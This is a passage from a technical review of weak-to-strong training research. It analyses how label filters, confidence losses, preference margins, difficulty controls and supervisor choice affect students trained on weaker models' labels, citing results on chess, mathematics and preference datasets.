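Results differed for other combinations of models and datasets. The Qwen student trained with the confidence loss on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, beat its supervisor by 1.2 points on familiar data but scored 0.4 points below it on Anthropic Harmless. Its PGR on the familiar data was inflated to 1,537.5% because the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the supervisor. ANCHOR also failed once, with Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, where it gained 0.3 points on familiar data but lost 2.6 on Anthropic Helpful.

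On unfamiliar data, the student did better than the supervisor after ordinary training in 22 of 24 tests, tied in one and lost by 0.04 points in the other, although the paper describes ordinary training as fragile. Both models became much less accurate on this data, which is a more serious problem than the student's one narrow loss.

Bad labels explain little of that drop. The next table shows how far the students fell short, on average, of a strong model trained on true labels from the dataset used for testing. The last column shows how much of the shortfall on unfamiliar data came from using weak labels instead of true ones. All figures are percentage points.

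| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Part due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

The remaining 5.22 points of the ordinary student's shortfall persisted even when the student had true labels from the original dataset, so correcting every weak label would have removed only about a fifth of the shortfall. ANCHOR had the smallest shortfall of the four methods, although it does not assess whether labels are correct.

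Margins can also become less useful as the student changes. Afzali and colleagues had the supervisor judge new responses that the student wrote during training. On HH-RLHF, weighting these labels gave a gold reward accuracy of 55.1%, slightly below the 56.3% for unweighted labels. Replacing the supervisor with a separate reward model gave 85.3%. The supervisor had learned from older responses, and they found that the new ones looked quite different.

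### Does a large margin mean a correct preference or an obvious one?

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons, in different orders, and averaged the ten margins for each pair of responses. The average was positive when the models favoured the response people had chosen, and negative when they favoured the other. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to judge a separate set of pairs and compared its choices with the human labels, in groups of 500.

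| Average margin | Human labels that matched GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Most negative | 16.4% |
| Near zero | 54.4% |
| Most positive | 95.6% |

This was a check on human labels, but it also applies to weak labels, which are the responses the models favour. Where the models most strongly contradicted the human label, GPT-4 agreed with them about 84% of the time, assuming it always chose one response. So the models' choices matched GPT-4's at both extremes, but agreement was close to chance in the middle. However, GPT-4 may share some of the models' biases, and models trained on the same data can share errors, as with supervisor ensembles in classification.

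Wang and colleagues divided the training data into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. The lowest two tenths produced models that did worse than guessing, and reversing the labels improved the models. The next two produced models close to chance. The other six worked well, but the highest tenth was not the best. Training loss on it quickly fell to almost zero while validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning superficial patterns.

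Their examples show why. In a pair with a very large margin, the user asked for a singer's home address, and one response refused while the other offered to provide it. In a pair with almost no margin, both responses asked a similar question about the user's running plans.

A large margin indicates an obvious preference, and on familiar data the obvious preference is usually correct. Dropping near-ties probably loses less useful training data than dropping hard problems does in mathematics. A hard problem still has a right answer that the student could learn, but when two responses are about equally good, the student learns little from either label. This may be why filtering by margin looked better on preferences than filtering by confidence did on many other tasks.

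The signal fails when the obvious difference is misleading. In an example from Hauptvogel and colleagues, the rules favoured a long answer about accessing the dark web with high confidence, but the human labeller preferred a short one. In an example from Afzali and colleagues, a supervisor gave a weight of 0.9999 to "You can download it from your browser" as a reply to someone who wanted to avoid paying taxes, which also contradicted the human label.

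Length is an easy cue to learn, but its relation to preference differs between datasets. Le and colleagues found that the longer response was preferred in 59% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons but only 43% of its harmlessness comparisons. A supervisor that learned to favour length from the helpfulness data could give large margins to many wrong labels in the harmlessness data.

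## Did the filters find wrong labels, or only remove hard examples?

A weak supervisor makes more of its mistakes on hard items, so a filter that removes either wrong labels or hard items leaves a training set that is both easier and more accurately labeled. High accuracy among the remaining labels or a better student therefore doesn't show whether the filter identified wrong labels or only removed hard items.

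Suppose a supervisor labels 500 easy items with 90% accuracy and 500 hard items with 50% accuracy. A filter that separates easy items from hard ones, but not right labels from wrong ones within either group, keeps only the 500 easy items. Purity (the share of labels that are correct) rises from 70% to 90%, and the filter's AUC for predicting correctness is 0.74. A perfect filter that kept all 700 correct labels would also raise the share of easy items, from 50% to 64%, because 450 of those labels are on easy items.

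The same problem exists in image classification, where people often clean datasets by keeping only the images with low training loss. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) points out that correctly labelled images can also have a high loss early in training if they are hard to learn. Lowering the loss threshold to exclude more wrong labels therefore risks removing more of these images too. The paper proposes tracking how the model's confidence changes, because confidence in the given label typically rises faster than confidence in every other class only when the label is correct. This method might fail on weak labels, since a student can also become more confident in its supervisor's systematic errors.

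### Two controls

A difficulty-matched control is a random sample with the same mix of easy and hard items as the filter's selection. If a student trained on this sample beats one trained on an ordinary random sample, the easier mix probably helped. If a student trained on the filter's selection does better still, the extra gain must come from something else, such as cleaner labels.

A relabelling control keeps the filter's items but replaces their weak labels with true ones, which shows how much harm the remaining label errors do. If a second student is trained on randomly chosen items with true labels, any difference between the two students comes from the choice of items.

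Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran both controls, but only for their hidden-state filter, and only in chess with Qwen3 models.

### Which items did the hidden-state filter keep?

Lichess gives every puzzle a difficulty rating based on how well people solve it. The puzzles that the hidden-state filter kept had a lower average rating than both a random sample and the puzzles that the confidence filters kept.

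The shift was even clearer in mathematics. The table shows how many Omni-MATH problems the filter kept for each supervisor and, in brackets, the share of kept labels that were correct. An automatic parser judged which labels were correct, and a model rechecked the answers the parser rejected.

| Difficulty level | Problems in the pool | Kept for Qwen3-1.7B | Kept for Qwen3-4B | Kept for Qwen3-8B |
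|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 (80%) | 223 (83%) | 261 (85%) |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 (67%) | 122 (75%) | 146 (73%) |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 (65%) | 41 (66%) | 44 (70%) |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 (19%) | 87 (45%) | 57 (42%) |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 (21%) | 70 (44%) | 53 (45%) |

For Qwen3-1.7B, the filter kept 71% of the easiest problems and less than 2% of the hardest. The two easiest levels made up a quarter of the pool but 83% of the labels it kept. Overall, 69% of the kept labels were correct, and almost all of those correct labels were on easier problems. Only 10 of the 51 labels kept from the two hardest levels were correct.

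A perfect filter would also have kept few hard problems, because this supervisor could solve few of them. The paper doesn't report how often the supervisor was right at each difficulty level, so we can't calculate the purity that a filter based on difficulty alone would have achieved.

In mathematics, the unfiltered baseline also favoured the levels where the supervisor did better, so it roughly controlled for difficulty. Easier problems are therefore a less plausible explanation for the hidden-state filter's small gains over this baseline than they would be for a larger gain over a purely random sample.

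### How much did easier puzzles help?

For the difficulty-matched control in chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues grouped the puzzles by rating and drew the same proportion from each group as the filter had kept. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of students trained on five sets. The true labels in the last column are for puzzles chosen without the filter.

| Student | Unfiltered | Difficulty-matched | Filtered | Filtered puzzles, true labels | Other puzzles, true labels |
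|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 39.9 |

Filtering raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by 3.3 points, and the difficulty-matched sample raised it by 2.7 points. Easier puzzles can therefore account for about 82% of the gain. For Qwen3-4B, they account for 2.7 of 8.4 points, or 32%. The two largest students did slightly worse on the difficulty-matched sample than on the unfiltered one, so an easier mix explains none of their gains.

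Cleaner labels plausibly explain most of the gain at 4B and 8B, where true labels on other puzzles helped about as much as the filter did. They don't fully explain the result for Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy rose by 6.0 points with the filter but only 1.8 with true labels, and fell by 2.2 with easier puzzles. Easier puzzles may help this student only when their labels are clean, or the filter may tend to keep puzzles that are useful for some other reason. Training on difficulty-matched puzzles with true labels would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

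Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that training on the selected puzzles changed the student's last layer in more consistent directions than training on other selections did. This consistency might explain why the selected puzzles were useful, but it might also have arisen because they were easier.

#### How far to trust the percentages

The difficulty-matched control has two weaknesses, which bias its results in opposite directions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe its labels as about as accurate as the unfiltered ones, but the supervisor should make fewer errors on an easier mix of examples. If it did, the 82% and 32% include some benefit from cleaner labels.

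However, the control matches puzzles by how hard they are for people, which may differ from how hard they are for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the answers of thousands of language models. Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no positive correlation with these estimates. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. The paper didn't study chess, but if the same is true of chess puzzles, the filter could still have picked the ones that are easier for models within each rating group. The control would then understate the effect of difficulty, including for the two largest students.

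Differences between training runs also matter. In a separate test, doubling the number of true labels from 25,000 to 50,000 lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 23.8% to 23.0% and Qwen3-4B's from 38.7% to 36.3%. Extra correct labels shouldn't lower accuracy, so a difference of a point or two in the table may well be noise. Qwen3-4B's unfiltered score was also suspiciously low, which makes its 32% especially uncertain. Noise is much less likely to explain the filtered Qwen3-14B's 8.2-point lead over its difficulty-matched control.

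### Some of the "wrong" labels were good moves

In chess, about 95% of the labels that the filter kept were correct according to the dataset. When the other 5% were replaced with the dataset's moves, all four students did slightly worse, by 0.1 to 1.8 points, although the change should have helped them.

One reason is that the dataset lists only one best move for each puzzle, and some positions have other good ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the kept moves that the dataset counted as wrong. Many were at least as strong as the listed move, and 66.1% led to a winning checkmate. Some of the filter's apparent errors were therefore good moves, and its true purity was higher than 95%.

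The students' losses are too small to show that the alternative moves were better for training. They do suggest that the few remaining errors did little harm, so a cleaner selection of the same puzzles would probably not have helped.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that the filter's advantage came mainly from its choice of puzzles. When both sets had true labels, the filtered puzzles were better than other puzzles by 3.7 points for Qwen3-14B and 1.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, but about a point worse for the other two students. The conclusion is reasonable for Qwen3-14B but not for all four students.

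### What does it cost to lose hard examples?

The filters' removal of hard items wouldn't matter if a student learned just as well from easy ones. In 2023, OpenAI tested whether models could do this by training them on easy items with true labels, so that label errors could not affect the results.

In chess, the models trained on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1,300. They did better than untrained models on the whole test set, and often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did no better, and sometimes slightly worse.

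For language tasks, OpenAI defined an item's difficulty by the smallest model that could answer it correctly, provided that every larger model also could. It then trained students on items up to a certain difficulty, varying that limit but keeping the number of items the same. Accuracy generally rose as the limit increased. For small students, it eventually fell again, typically once the items became too hard for them. Large students often did well even when they trained only on easy items.

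Learning from easy data looked more effective when GPT-4 judged which questions were easier. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard even when small models could answer them. A noisy measure like this leaves some hard questions in the "easy" set, which makes learning from easy data look more effective than it is.

#### Later evidence on easy training data

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, were more optimistic. They tested models on hard questions and calculated

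supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

where all three scores are for the same hard questions. The result was usually between 70% and 100%, on science, trivia and mathematics questions. Easy data could even be better than hard data when the hard questions had more label errors or cost more to label. This is the best argument for a filter that removes hard items, because a weak supervisor's labels are least accurate on exactly those items.

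Kordi and colleagues challenged this result in 2025. They divided the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training on the easiest questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, helped on questions of similar difficulty but not on those in the harder half. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, training sometimes made a model worse.

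Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies define difficulty. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures and compared broad groups of easy and hard questions. They got similar results with one measure based on models' errors, and saw signs of a decline when the difficulty gap was large enough. Kordi and colleagues used much narrower groups, which made large gaps easier to study but left little training data. The smallest benchmark had only about 76 questions per group, so some of the declines may come from training repeatedly on very few examples.

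Difficulty for models matters more than difficulty for people in weak-to-strong training, because a filter removes examples that are hard for the supervisor. The results of Kordi and colleagues are therefore more relevant here, and they suggest that a strict filter has a real drawback.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own answers. Students trained only on very easy or only on very hard mathematics problems generally did worse than students trained on a varied set. The three sets came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the difference.

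#### Hard preferences

Preference data may be an exception. Gao, Li and colleagues (*Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, 2025) trained models on half of a preference dataset and used the models' loss on the other half to measure how hard each comparison was. They then trained four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On both datasets, training on the easiest 50% or 60% of the comparisons produced better models than training on the full set.

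To test whether wrong labels were the cause, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of comparisons in one dataset. This didn't help, and they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. But reversing the labels helps only if most of them are wrong. If half are wrong, as one would expect when two responses are about equally good, reversing them leaves just as many errors. The test therefore rules out that most of these labels were wrong, but about half of them still could have been.

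Removing the hardest comparisons can improve a chat model even if the filter has no information about which labels are wrong. This may explain some of the success of Afzali and colleagues' margin filter. The best share of data to keep also depended on the model. Gao and colleagues estimated it at 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion.

### Reusing the discarded questions

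*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* proposes a way to get clean labels without losing the hard questions that its consistency filter removes. As the filter became stricter, the average difficulty of the remaining MATH problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. The topics also became less varied, with the share of counting and probability problems falling from 10.8% to 4.3%.

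Llama 3 70B's accuracy on MATH rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. It scored 27.2% when the supervisor's most frequent answer had to appear in at least 30% of its attempts, 34.4% when the threshold was 70%, and 22.6% when the answers had to be unanimous, which is worse than the supervisor's 23.8%. DeepSeek 67B scored highest, 21.2%, with the most lenient threshold tested, and fell to 12.0% with a threshold of 90%. The paper attributes the declines to the loss of hard and varied problems. But stricter filters also left fewer problems, and the paper doesn't compare the filtered sets with random samples of the same size, so the smaller training sets may also explain the declines.

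The proposed method adds a second stage:

1. The student trains on the questions that pass the consistency filter.
2. The trained student, which is now usually better than its supervisor, answers the discarded questions several times.
3. A second consistency filter keeps the questions on which the student's answers mostly agree.
4. A fresh copy of the original strong model trains on both sets.

The table shows the best result for each stage, in percent. The last column gives the number of second-stage thresholds that improved on the first stage they started from.

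| Student | Test | First stage only | Both stages | Strong ceiling | Settings that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 16 of 16 |
| Llama 3 70B | MATH | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 4 of 15 |
| DeepSeek 67B | GSM8K | 71.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 12 of 16 |
| DeepSeek 67B | MATH | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 8 of 13 |

The second stage raised the best results by 0.6 to 1.8 points, much less than the first stage did. These figures are also biased in the method's favour, because each comes from the highest of 13 to 16 test scores. For Llama 3 on MATH, the second stage usually made the student worse, although the paper says that it consistently improved performance.

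The evidence is better for DeepSeek on MATH, because the paper also reports results for ten of those settings on about 5,000 test problems instead of 500. Nine of the ten improved, and the best score rose from 20.0% to 21.3%. The gains were largest with the strictest first filter, a threshold of 50%, where accuracy rose from 16.8% to between 18.4% and 20.5%. One would expect this pattern if the second stage restores useful questions that the first stage removed.

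#### Does the second filter matter?

The paper also reports results from adding all of the student's new answers without filtering them. The table shows Llama 3 70B's accuracy on GSM8K, in percent.

| First threshold | First stage only | Second stage, filtered | Second stage, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.0 | 80.9 | 78.3 |
| 60% | 80.1 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| 70% | 80.3 | 81.2 | 80.3 |
| 80% | 80.1 | 80.7 | 79.6 |

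Adding every answer never helped, so label quality still matters when the hard questions are added back, and the second stage's benefit doesn't come just from having more questions. The filtered column again shows the best of four thresholds, but the average over all four is about 0.4 to 1 point above the first stage.

The second filter restores the questions that the student answers consistently but, like the first, leaves out those that the student also finds hard. A third round with DeepSeek added at most 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH, again at the best threshold.

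Chan and colleagues give a similar reason for including doubtful steps when they trained their biology reward model. Their labellers agreed on most steps of the easy solutions, where agreement is trivial, so filtering only for agreement would have filled the training set with those solutions.

### Which signals still need this test?

Only the hidden-state filter seems to have had a difficulty-matched test. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not run one for log-probability, stated confidence, reward models or agreement between supervisors, although their main comparison included all of these. Guo and Yang's multi-prompt entropy and Afzali and colleagues' preference margins have not had one either. Some of these signals may work mainly by finding easy items. This matters most for agreement, because two weak models usually agree on easy questions and the agreement filter hurt several of the larger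 students.

Some methods, such as the auxiliary confidence loss, keep every item in the training set, including the hard questions. Models trained with them can still learn wrong answers to those questions.

The two larger OLMo2 students in chess also need a relabelling control. It would show whether the choice of puzzles explains why they did much worse with filtered labels than with true ones.

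Most datasets don't have difficulty ratings like those on Lichess, but researchers can estimate difficulty from the answers of many other models. Kordi and colleagues did this with public results, so it doesn't always require running the models again. The estimates need true answers, which these experiments already have for scoring the students.

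## How did results depend on the gap between supervisor and student?

The "gap" between supervisor and student can mean either how often the supervisor is wrong or how much more capable the student is. A less accurate supervisor produces more wrong labels for a filter to remove. A more capable student has better predictions of its own to compare with a doubtful label, but it may also lose more when a filter removes hard examples.

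Few experiments change only the supervisor or only the student. Burns and colleagues tried many combinations of supervisor and student, using models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Lang and colleagues gave the same student two different supervisors. In most of their experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same supervisor and changed the student's size.

PGR complicates the comparison because both kinds of gap affect its denominator. Suppose a supervisor scores 20% and a small student with a ceiling of 40% scores 30%. The student's PGR is 50%. A larger student with the same supervisor and a ceiling of 60% that scores 32% has a PGR of 30%, although it is more accurate.

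### What happened without a filter?

In OpenAI's 2023 results for ordinary training on weak labels, the effect of model size on PGR depended strongly on the domain. On language tasks, PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. It was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, PGR also rose with the supervisor's size, but it fell as the student grew. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. In reward modelling, PGR was low even when the gap in compute was fairly small.

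One plausible reason is that large pretrained models can already do many of the language tasks, so weak labels mainly need to indicate which task to perform. In chess, the student may depend more on the labels to learn which moves are good.

These different baselines help explain why a method can do well in one domain and poorly in another. For example, Burns and colleagues trained students in a chain, with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, so that each step crossed a smaller gap. Chains helped in chess, especially for the largest students. They helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling, where PGR did not fall as the gap grew. The auxiliary confidence loss relies on the student's own answers, so it suits tasks that large students can already do well.

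Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, although they had more capacity to fit them. In reward modelling with large gaps, however, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the labels once, whereas with small gaps it typically kept rising. Stopping training when accuracy on the true labels peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points.

OpenAI's chess pattern did not hold for every family of models. In the unfiltered chess runs by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, PGR (calculated here from the reported accuracies) fell from 67% for OLMo2-1B to 38% for OLMo2-13B, but rose from 46% for Qwen3-0.6B to 95% for Qwen3-14B. The two largest students were almost equally accurate, at 38.3% for OLMo2-13B and 38.1% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B had a much higher PGR because its supervisor was worse and its ceiling was lower (39.9%, compared with 54.5% for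 OLMo2-13B).

### The same student with different supervisors

Lang and colleagues trained Qwen-14B on labels from either GPT-2 (65% to 67% accurate) or Qwen-1.8B (79% to 84% accurate). The table shows PGR in percent. The last row shows their own method, which replaces a weak label when a classifier predicts that the student knows the answer.

| Training | SciQ: GPT-2 | SciQ: Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ: GPT-2 | BoolQ: Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA: GPT-2 | CosmosQA: Qwen-1.8B |
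|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.0 | 44.8 | 3.9 | 17.6 | 21.4 | 21.2 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 61.0 | 59.4 | −10.8 | 32.9 | 27.5 | 20.9 |
| Reverse KL loss | 48.1 | 50.0 | 5.5 | 33.7 | 30.7 | 31.4 |
| Selective method | 64.8 | 70.8 | 14.9 | 40.7 | 35.2 | 44.6 |

On SciQ and CosmosQA, but not BoolQ, ordinary training closed almost the same share of the gap with both supervisors, even though GPT-2 was 12 to 19 points less accurate than the other supervisor.

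The effect of the confidence loss did not vary consistently with the supervisor's accuracy. On SciQ, the loss raised PGR by about 15 points with either supervisor, GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. On BoolQ, it lowered PGR by 15 points with GPT-2 and raised it by 15 with Qwen-1.8B. On CosmosQA, it raised PGR with GPT-2 and barely changed it with Qwen-1.8B.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that the loss helps most when the gap is large, which was based on results such as the rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. That result came from pairing a very weak supervisor with a very capable student, GPT-4, whereas Lang and colleagues changed only the supervisor. OpenAI's smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with ordinary training, so the student's capability may matter more than the size of the gap. Three datasets are too few to settle this.

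The reverse KL loss was more dependable and was the only alternative loss that beat ordinary training in all six comparisons, although it added only 0.4 to 2.1 points of accuracy. It weights the mismatch between student and supervisor by the student's probabilities, whereas ordinary cross-entropy uses the supervisor's probabilities as weights.

The trend for the selective method depends on the measure. The next table shows its gains over ordinary training.

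| Dataset | Accuracy gain: GPT-2 | Accuracy gain: Qwen-1.8B | PGR gain: GPT-2 | PGR gain: Qwen-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | +5.4 | +2.5 | +18.8 | +26.0 |
| BoolQ | +2.8 | +2.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 |
| CosmosQA | +3.1 | +2.5 | +13.8 | +23.4 |

The method improved accuracy more with the weaker supervisor on all three datasets, but it improved PGR more with the stronger one. This is because PGR divides the accuracy gain by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, which was less than half as large for the stronger supervisor. As before, accuracy is the more reliable measure.

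Filters have also tended to help more when the supervisor is weaker. OpenAI's confidence filter helped when about 60% of labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. On three of four datasets, Guo and Yang's entropy filter improved Llama3-8B more with labels from Llama2-7B than with labels from the stronger Mistral-7B.

This pattern did not hold in mathematics. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on labels from three supervisors, which scored 4.3%, 10.9% and 18.9% on AIME problems. Without filtering, the student scored between 26.0% and 27.2% with all three supervisors, and the hidden-state filter added 0.6 or 0.7 points with each. Log-probability helped only with the strongest supervisor, which was the same model as the student. The better supervisors also supplied more training problems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their accuracy. Qwen models can also improve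 from spurious rewards, which may explain why the choice of supervisor mattered so little.

### Larger students with the same supervisor

The other experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues used students of different sizes. The table shows each filter's gain over unfiltered labels, in percentage points, first for the smallest student and then the largest.

| Signal | OLMo2, multiple choice | Qwen3, multiple choice | OLMo2, chess | Qwen3, chess |
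|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | +1.5, +6.2 (grew) | +2.4, +1.1 (shrank) | +2.7, +3.2 (no trend) | +4.9, +6.0 (no trend) |
| Log-probability | +0.2, +0.4 (no trend) | +0.2, −0.3 (no trend) | +2.4, +2.4 (no trend) | +0.9, −0.6 (no trend) |
| Log-probability with five examples | +1.0, +3.2 (grew) | +2.6, +0.5 (shrank) | not tested | not tested |
| Stated confidence | not tested | not tested | +0.5, +0.4 (no trend) | −3.3, −4.7 (no trend) |
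| Agreement | +0.2, +2.0 (grew) | +0.5, −0.9 (shrank) | not tested | not tested |
| Reward model | −2.9, +3.7 (grew) | −0.2, +0.1 (no trend) | not tested | not tested |

No signal's advantage changed consistently with student size. On multiple choice, four of the five signals helped larger OLMo2 students more, but none showed the same trend with Qwen3. The advantage of hidden states and log-probability with five examples fell as Qwen3 students got larger, mostly between the smallest student, which was the same model as its supervisor, and the next smallest.

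On multiple-choice tasks, filtering mostly helped students more when unfiltered labels had hurt them more. For OLMo2, true labels beat unfiltered ones by a margin that rose from 0.6 points for the smallest student to 6.5 for the largest, so a good filter could help larger students more. Much of this increase came from OpenBookQA, where unfiltered labels were unusually harmful. On the other four datasets, the hidden-state filter added about 2.1 points for OLMo2-7B and 1.6 for OLMo2-13B, so its benefit did not keep growing with size.

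In chess, the hidden-state filter improved OLMo2 students by 2.7 to 4.2 points at every size, while the gain from true labels rose from 3.0 to 16.2 points as the students got larger. The filter therefore achieved a smaller share of the possible improvement in larger students. The source of its gain may also change with student size, since easier puzzles helped only the smaller students in the difficulty-matched control.

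The number of puzzles retained can change which model size does better with filtered labels than with true ones. With 10,000 chess puzzles, Qwen3-4B did better on filtered labels than on true ones (30.2% against 28.4%), while Qwen3-1.7B did worse (17.1% against 18.6%). With 25,000 puzzles, Qwen3-4B did worse on filtered labels (33.5% against 38.7%) and Qwen3-1.7B did better (27.4% against 23.8%). Differences between training runs may be large enough to hide a trend or create a false one.

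Comparing the two families doesn't isolate the effect of the supervisor's accuracy either. On multiple choice, the retention budget increased with the supervisor's accuracy, up to a cap of 2,000 labels. Students also made three passes over smaller sets but one pass over sets that reached the cap.

### Do students gain more from supervisors unlike themselves?

Two supervisors can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether a student gains more from a supervisor whose mistakes are less like its own. Their similarity score is

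similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models that give the correct answers the same average probabilities as these two do. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than those independent models would, and the maximum score is 1.

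In the earlier example, two supervisors are each right on 70% of yes/no questions, so we would expect them to agree on 58% by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, and are certain of every answer, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. Calculating the score requires some true labels, because chance agreement depends on the models' accuracy. The score also compares whole models, so it can't identify individual wrong labels.

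Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 yes/no tasks. They used the auxiliary confidence loss and measured each student's gain from its own initial accuracy, as Recovery does. On average, the "weak" supervisors were more accurate (79.2%) than the students were at the start (75.1%), and the students reached 82.5% after training.

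Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, so similarity could account for about 72% of the variation in gains. But the correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the initial difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, and similarity then accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation.

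The correlation of −0.35 could easily be chance, because the 180 training runs resemble 15 independent observations more than 180. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task. Goel and colleagues also dropped some supervisors because they were less accurate than the students and made the students worse on some tasks. The results are better evidence about which tasks benefit from weak labels than about which supervisor to choose.

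A second analysis shows that students do learn from what their supervisors know. Goel and colleagues also trained the strong models on true labels, then looked at the test questions that the weak supervisor got right and these models got wrong. Students trained on weak labels answered 42.2% of these questions correctly. When the supervisor and the model trained on true labels were both wrong, students answered only about 10% correctly, roughly what random differences between training runs would produce.

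Methods that let the student overrule its supervisor may therefore reject some labels the student could have learned from. The opportunity to learn from the supervisor may shrink as models improve, however. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes.

### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

Similarity before training doesn't show which errors the student will learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study this mathematically for linear students, such as a final layer trained on fixed features. In the simplest case, the student reproduces the part of the supervisor's error that its features can express and filters out the rest. Measured as squared error,

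supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + floor

The floor is the error the student would make even if it were trained on true labels. The student therefore beats its supervisor only if the supervisor error it filters out is larger than the floor.

A less accurate supervisor can produce a better student. Suppose the student's error is a floor of 1 plus the error it inherits from its supervisor. If one supervisor has an error of 4 and the student inherits all of it, the student's error is 5. If another has an error of 9 but the student inherits only 2 of it, the student's error is 3. Li and Cai give a similar example with two cases in which the supervisors' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. OpenAI's side experiment on science questions fits this account, because the student filtered out random errors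 but copied errors that came from its own features.

Li and Cai then simulated 2,000 sets of ten supervisors under each of two conditions. The student could represent 15 of the errors' 60 dimensions. When the errors pointed in random directions, the student inherited about a quarter of each supervisor's error, and supervisors' accuracy predicted their students' performance fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70. When the inherited share varied widely between supervisors, the correlation fell to 0.34.

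Accuracy was still somewhat informative in the second condition, and the researchers chose how widely the inherited share varied. The experiments were entirely synthetic, so the 0.34 figure does not measure how often accuracy misleads people choosing between real language models, which Li and Cai leave as an open question.

They also prove that unlabelled data cannot generally show which supervisor is better for the student. Their proof uses two situations with identical inputs, supervisor predictions and trained students, but different true answers. In the first situation, the first supervisor's student has a squared error 1 higher than its supervisor's, while the second supervisor's student has a squared error 3 lower than its supervisor's. In the second situation, these results are swapped. No method can tell the two situations apart without true labels or further assumptions. RAVEN and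 other methods that weight supervisors by agreement therefore depend on assumptions about how the supervisors' errors are related.

The number of true labels needed can be modest. If the weights for m supervisors must add up to 1, the expected excess error from choosing them with n true labels is at most

v² × (m − 1) / n

Here v² is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input, and the excess is measured against the best possible weights. With ten supervisors, labels coded as 1 and −1, and 900 true labels, the expected excess is at most 0.01. The bound doesn't grow with the number of features the student uses. But it assumes a linear student and exact knowledge of everything except the true answers, so it doesn't directly apply to fine-tuned language models.

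Reliability signals have a similar limitation, because they estimate whether a label is wrong, not whether the student would learn the error.
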